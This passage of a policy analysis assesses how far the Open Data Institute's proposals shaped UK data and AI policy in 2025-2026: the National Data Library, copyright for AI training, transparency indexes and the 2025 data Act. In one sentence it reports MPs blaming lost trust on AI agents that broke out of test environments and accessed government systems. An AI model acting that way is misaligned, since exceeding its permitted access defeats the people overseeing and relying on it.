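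Both studies tested what models had memorised. A chatbot that searches the web does not need to have memorised the Child Benefit rules or the number of rail injuries, but it does need to find the official source and read it. The 2024 results are a poor guide to the answers people see now that models are stronger and can search.

### NDL-Lite

The ODI took up this problem in early 2026 by building a small library of its own. *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes how the ODI collected open data from six government sources, restructured it to fit its framework for AI-ready data, and let AI agents work with the result. Simperl's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* gives the total as 38 gigabytes and more than 100,000 files. Horton's *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (2026) calls the files datasets, but one dataset can consist of many files.

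In one demonstration, an agent combined official data on electric vehicle chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates and produced a short report on rural business opportunities in under a minute. Other tasks went badly. A search for crime statistics returned releases from individual local authorities that could not be combined. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not changed since 2018, and the ODI could not get the newer version through the software interface of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In such cases, agents often turned to news articles and commercial databases. ONS data worked much better because it had clear titles and consistent formats, even though it lacked metadata.

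This demonstration is more relevant to current AI than the 2024 experiments, but neither the ODI's summary nor Simperl reported how often agents avoided official data or how often their answers were wrong as a result. The ODI also concluded that it is "not difficult to get started". That is true of open data, which anyone may copy. The ODI copied it into one central collection, despite recommending a federated library. NDL-Lite did not address the harder problem of sharing confidential records between departments.

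### What the government built

The National Data Library became part of AI policy in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The Open Data Institute welcomed the plan but said it lacked formal standards for data quality and an explanation of how users would shape the library. In June 2025 the government announced more than £100 million for the library.

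DSIT reported in the UK government's *National Data Library* (January 2026) that it had finished its "discovery phase", published guidelines for making government datasets AI-ready, and begun five "kickstarter" projects. Two of these suit the ODI's approach. One prepares legal data from the National Archives for AI, and the other makes Met Office weather data easier to use. The projects on energy bills and on work and long-term illness are closer to the Tony Blair Institute's idea of linked personal records. The largest health datasets will go through a separate service with up to £600 million in funding, about six times the library's budget.

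The library grew out of data.gov.uk. *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026), a post on the Data in government blog, acknowledges that the site had suffered from underinvestment, particularly since 2017, and that at least a quarter of its links led to error pages. The site's staff began to select the most useful data and group it by theme, alongside the old directory.

The National Data Library launched in June 2026, not in June 2025 as the GOV.UK page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) states. The same page says that DSIT set up the group in September 2025 to advise on the library's design, and the January 2026 update still referred to work "to create" it. Ministers announced the funding in June 2025, according to the UK government's *Platforms to share and use data*. O'Malley's *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* reported the renaming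 of data.gov.uk on the day it happened, which was also the day the government announced a project on children's readiness for school. The UK government's *Faster support for children to get school ready* dates that announcement to Friday 5 June 2026, and the Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) followed on 11 June.

The National Data Library soon changed hands. In July Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT, and Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) raised questions about where the Government Digital Service, which runs the library, would go. A day later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) settled that the service would join the expanded culture department, DCMS. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office. This division was awkward for the ODI,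 which wants AI policy to begin with data. The advisory group closed in September, a year after it began.

Lanman and Panayotova (2026), in *The National Data Library*, described how the team continued the clean-up by testing 250,260 links in June, finding possible errors in 89,217. Some were false alarms, for instance where a website blocked automated visitors, so the team asked publishers and ran further tests in a real browser. By 12 November it had removed 60,818 broken links and repaired others, cutting the broken share from over 30% to about 7%. This saves users a lot of time, but removing dead links does not restore the data they pointed to.

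By October the team had also published more than 70 pages of selected data. The National Data Library (2026) roadmap lists better search as current work, clearer access for software as the next step, and AI features only as a long-term aim. The library held no personal data when it launched.

### Open data and the postcode file

The library's staff cannot make other departments publish data or follow standards, both of which the roadmap lists as out of scope. Ian Murray, the digital minister at the time of the launch, told O'Malley that he preferred "more carrot than stick" and wanted as much of the data as possible to be open. O'Malley thought this a missed opportunity, pointing out that the Government Digital Service had transformed government websites in the 2010s because it could block other departments' digital spending. Senior civil servants interviewed by the Global Government Forum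 mostly blamed the lack of data sharing on perceived risk and weak incentives, and rarely on the law. If departments see more risk than reward in sharing, a minister's encouragement is unlikely to get them to do the dull work of repairing their data.

The ODI's request for publication by default has therefore led to a better catalogue, but no duty to publish data in it. Users still notice the gaps. Ritchie (2026), in *UK by Numbers*, explained that she built her own website of British statistics in her spare time because the official figures were scattered and the latest versions were hard to find.

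Royal Mail still held the Postcode Address File, the one dataset the ODI had named, when the library launched. The Tony Blair Institute had also wanted address data to be more widely available. When O'Malley asked Murray whether he endorsed opening the file, the minister said only that the data was "very valuable and very useful" and that the government had no rule yet for deciding which data to give away and which to sell. The October roadmap does not mention the file.

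### Agreement and influence

Much of what the government did matches the ODI's recommendations, but other organisations had recommended it too. The January 2026 update listed five organisations whose work officials had considered: the ODI, Public Digital, the Startup Coalition, the Tony Blair Institute and the Wellcome Trust. This is good evidence that officials read the ODI's work. The Startup Coalition had a more direct way to advise the government, since its director co-chaired the advisory group, whose published list of members included nobody from the ODI.

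The library also leaves data with the organisations that publish it, as the ODI wanted, but data.gov.uk had worked that way for years. The repairs began before NDL-Lite reached the press in late March 2026, so the prototype did not prompt them. The ODI's influence is most plausible in the guidance on AI-ready data, which closely follows the ODI's central request. But the government credited only unnamed "stakeholders", and Onward had asked for AI-ready data before the ODI took up the library.

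## What rules should govern the data used to train AI

The National Data Library covers the government's own data, but developers train most large models on books, news articles, pictures and web pages that belong to other people. The ODI wanted stronger rules for this material. It reasoned that rights, disclosure and public participation build trust, and that trust brings developers more data and more customers. Its opponents think such rules would mainly drive developers to other countries.

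The ODI's theory has some support. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. Buick (2025) similarly argued in *Copyright and AI training data* that customers may stop buying AI models altogether if they cannot tell good ones from bad. But the MPs blamed recent damage to trust on AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, which better-documented training data would not obviously have prevented.

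### The case for looser copyright

British law does not clearly allow companies to copy works to train commercial models. Onward, the think tank that proposed a "British Library for Data", published a briefing, labelled as its author's own opinion, that argues for changing this. On this view, a model learns patterns from works without storing them, much as a PhD student learns from thousands of texts, so the law should restrict outputs that copy a work but not restrict the training itself.

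Onward argues in its briefing that legal uncertainty has already pushed AI training abroad. None of the most prominent language models are trained in Britain, and even Stability AI, a London company, says it trains its models elsewhere. Onward thinks compulsory licensing would push more training abroad without paying creators much, because nobody can collect permissions for the whole internet and each work adds very little to a model. It wants a broad copyright exception like those in Japan and Singapore, but would accept an opt-out if it relied on simple existing tools such as robots.txt, a file that lists pages web crawlers should not visit.

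The Tony Blair Institute also favoured an exception with an opt-out, but it offered creators more. It thought robots.txt too limited, wanted developers to disclose more, and proposed a dedicated scheme to pay creators. Its main objection to stricter rules was that a developer could copy British works in a country that permits it and then offer the finished model in Britain. To prevent this, Britain would have to apply its copyright rules to imported models, and might lose access to some of the best ones.

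That objection is hard to answer. The comparison with human learning is weaker, because developers usually have to copy a work at least once to train on it, and Buick noted that models sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word. The Tony Blair Institute itself accepted that some training material can be recovered from a finished model.

The location of training does not prove that copyright is the cause, either. The Onward briefing also criticises planning rules that hinder data centres and the highest industrial electricity costs in the developed world, each of which could deter a company from training a model in the UK. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* describes the economic effect of the current law as uncertain, though "potentially limiting growth".

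The briefing also cites an estimate that missing out on AI's benefits could cost Britain between £106 billion and £175 billion by 2035, while training on the open web puts at most £8.3 billion of the creative sector at risk. These figures are not a fair comparison of the copyright options, because Britain could still get most of the benefits by using models trained abroad. The briefing expects this to remain possible if the law stays as it is, but does not treat it as certain.

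### The case for consent

Many creators want developers to ask first and pay. Phelan asked for consent, proper licensing and fair pay in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition on Parliament's website that passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026. It would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they had used, in enough detail for creators to find their own. After Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement in the United States, publishers urged the government to go further and force AI companies to license content, Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*. The settlement shows that a large developer can afford to pay a great deal. But it concerned pirated books, so it does not establish that training on lawfully obtained copies requires a licence.

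Creators also object to the work an opt-out would give them. In *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, a policy brief from King's College London, Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026) pointed out that rights holders would have to find every place their work appears online, learn each website's procedure and pay for enforcement. A photographer may not control the sites that display her pictures. If the law required consent, the developer would have to do this work instead.

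### What licensing would cost small developers

The ODI sympathised with creators but feared that expensive licences would leave AI to the largest companies. In *Opted out* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke likewise feared that in a licensing market without government intervention, the biggest developers would sign deals, smaller ones would have no clear route to good data, and many rights holders would still not be paid properly.

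British copyright law restricts university researchers less than start-ups, because it already lets them copy works for non-commercial research. But Onward's author noted that universities and the NHS often work with private companies or hope to sell what they develop, and such projects may not qualify for this exception.

Collective bargaining, which the ODI proposed, would solve part of this problem. Aplin and colleagues reported that participants in an October 2025 workshop repeatedly said it had great potential. They wanted the government to support bargaining bodies in particular sectors, test data trusts or cooperatives, clarify the law on collective negotiation, and make sure creators without an institution behind them could take part.

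With such bodies, a start-up could buy one licence instead of negotiating thousands, but it might still be unable to afford it. A collective strong enough to win good terms from Google could set a price that only Google can pay, unless it charges small firms less or the government regulates its fees. Aplin and colleagues did not propose a way to set prices. A British collective would also have little power over a company that trains its models in California. Collective bargaining makes licensing easier and gives individual creators more power, but the ODI would still have to choose between higher payments to creators and cheaper data for small developers.

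### The government drops its preferred option

The government consulted on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It set out four options:

- leave the law as it was;
- strengthen copyright, so that developers would need licences;
- introduce a broad text and data mining exception;
- introduce an exception that lets rights holders opt out, together with transparency rules.

Ministers preferred the exception with an opt-out. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, and the creative industries campaigned hard against the exception. The dispute then delayed the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the Lords and Commons sent back and forth. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), the two Houses compromised when the government agreed to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by 18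 March 2026.

The UK government met that deadline with its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report was cautious, according to Osborne Clarke's summary. The government no longer preferred the opt-out exception, partly because creators opposed it and partly because ministers doubted that the available technology would let people opt out effectively, but it named no replacement. Ministers agreed that rights holders "should be fairly remunerated", but found too little evidence to justify intervening in a new and growing licensing market. Osborne Clarke thought the delay left both sides without legal certainty.

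The courts were considering part of the question. In 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in Britain. Getty then took the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explained. Osborne Clarke expected the appeal to consider whether a developer can be liable for bringing a model trained abroad into Britain. Such liability would reduce the advantage of training elsewhere, which bears directly on the Tony Blair Institute's practical objection.

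By the autumn it was unclear which department was responsible for AI and copyright. The business department had answered Phelan's petition in August, the Cabinet Office handled AI strategy, and the culture department said only that it would work with others. Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, asked the minister for creative industries which department was in charge in a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked about support for collective licensing, and when the government would begin a consultation on digital replicas of artists that had been due that summer.

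Britain had so far left the law as it was, which was the first option. The government's initial assessment had found that this would not deliver the control, transparency and access it wanted. The ODI had asked the government to clarify the scope of the copyright exceptions, but it had not done so.

### What developers disclose

The ODI built an AI Data Transparency Index to measure how well developers document their data. The ODI assessed 22 models, looking for detailed and accessible documentation, consistent use of transparency tools, and explanations of decisions made during development. It rated five providers as highly mature and six as medium. The other eleven shared little or poor-quality information.

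*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a separate annual comparison of 13 major AI companies, also found them especially secretive about training data. Their average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. That drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers made the questions more demanding and added four companies, two of which tied for last place with 14 points (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The other two newcomers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26 although they let people download their models, so an "open" model can still come with very little information about its data. IBM scored 95, which suggests that commercial developers could disclose far more than most of them do.

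A legal duty does not guarantee disclosure either. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI and Google for releasing major models with only very brief descriptions. Smaller developers have done better. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and failed only Microsoft's. Since small teams can write an adequate summary, large companies cannot reasonably cite cost as a reason not to.

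But a summary may not tell a novelist whether a developer used her book. She would need something close to a list of works, which Phelan's petition requested. Buick warned that accurate details of every item would be expensive to compile and could drive out small developers. He also cited a Washington Post investigation, which reported that many AI developers kept no internal records of their training data for fear that the records could be used against them in court.

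Buick's main objection to relying on disclosure is that it only helps people enforce existing law. If the novelist learns that a developer copied her book in a country where this is legal, she still has no right to payment. In the EU, the summaries are supposed to help rights holders use their opt-out, so the opt-out's weaknesses also limit the summaries. He concluded that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

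The ODI also wanted disclosure for other purposes, such as finding bias, so this does not refute its position. But the value of disclosure to creators depends on whether developers need permission to train on their work, which the ODI left open.

The British government was still undecided about disclosure in August 2026. In its reply to Phelan, it promised to examine best practice and consider a legal duty to disclose, provided that the information would be useful and the burden on developers proportionate.

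### Data rights in the 2025 Act

Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The ODI had asked Labour in September 2024 to pass this legislation, but the government had not yet published the text, so the ODI was not endorsing the final clauses. The Act meets some of the ODI's earlier requests but not others.

| What the ODI wanted | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Keep impact assessments and make them available | Kept the existing duty to write them, with no duty to publish |
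| Protect subject access requests | Kept the right, but organisations need only make a "reasonable and proportionate" search |
| Make the data protection regulator answer to Parliament instead of the government | Created a new Information Commission, with ministers still choosing its chair |
| Let non-profit groups complain without instructions from a victim | No such right |
| Require public bodies to report on their algorithms | No such duty |
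| Expand smart data schemes | Gave ministers power to set up new schemes |
| Give researchers access to data about online harms | Gave ministers power to require it through regulations |

Labour left out some of the Conservative proposals that the ODI had criticised, including the power for ministers to set the regulator's priorities. But it loosened the rules on automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records.

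The ODI had the most success with its recommendations for more data sharing, although even there the Act mostly gives ministers powers they may choose not to use. It had the least success with its proposals for new ways for people to challenge what organisations do with their data. These are still needed. MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know when AI affects them, and that gaps between regulators leave some victims without redress.

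### The AI bill

Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years after the election, the government had not introduced a bill to create them. In a September 2026 letter, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the business committee that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration (Narayan, 2026). Two months later, the committee complained that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable AI models.

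On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted common international principles before any further national law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hoped the G20 countries would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. It would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and steering the technology towards beneficial uses. The government gave no timetable for a British bill.

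The ODI wanted any AI law to deal with data, but by 2026 the debate had shifted to safety. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the prime minister reading from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. The business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, such as the lack of a power to halt a dangerous model, none of which concerned training data. Even if Burnham gets his compact, "transparency" may mean reporting accidents and test results rather than the contents of datasets.

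Labour rights in the data supply chain received even less attention. Neither Burnham's four areas nor the committee's ten gaps cover the people who label and moderate data, and the 2025 Act is not an employment law. The ODI has continued to study the subject, but its request for legislation has made no progress.

### Whether the public gained a say

The ODI had hoped that public dialogues would lead to citizens' assemblies with power to make decisions. On training data, the government only held a consultation, and ministers had no obligation to follow the result. The 11,500 responses helped persuade ministers to abandon their preferred option, but the campaigners succeeded through ordinary political pressure. Phelan's petition received a written reply, and would have needed 100,000 signatures before Parliament considered a debate.

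The government's plans for the next stage are also narrower than the ODI's. In its reply to the petition, the government said it was consulting creators and rights holders, AI developers, legal and technical experts, standards bodies and Parliament. It also promised a working group for small and independent creative organisations, which gives illustrators and musicians a better chance of being heard. The list does not include people whose forum posts or chatbot conversations become training data, unless they are also creators.
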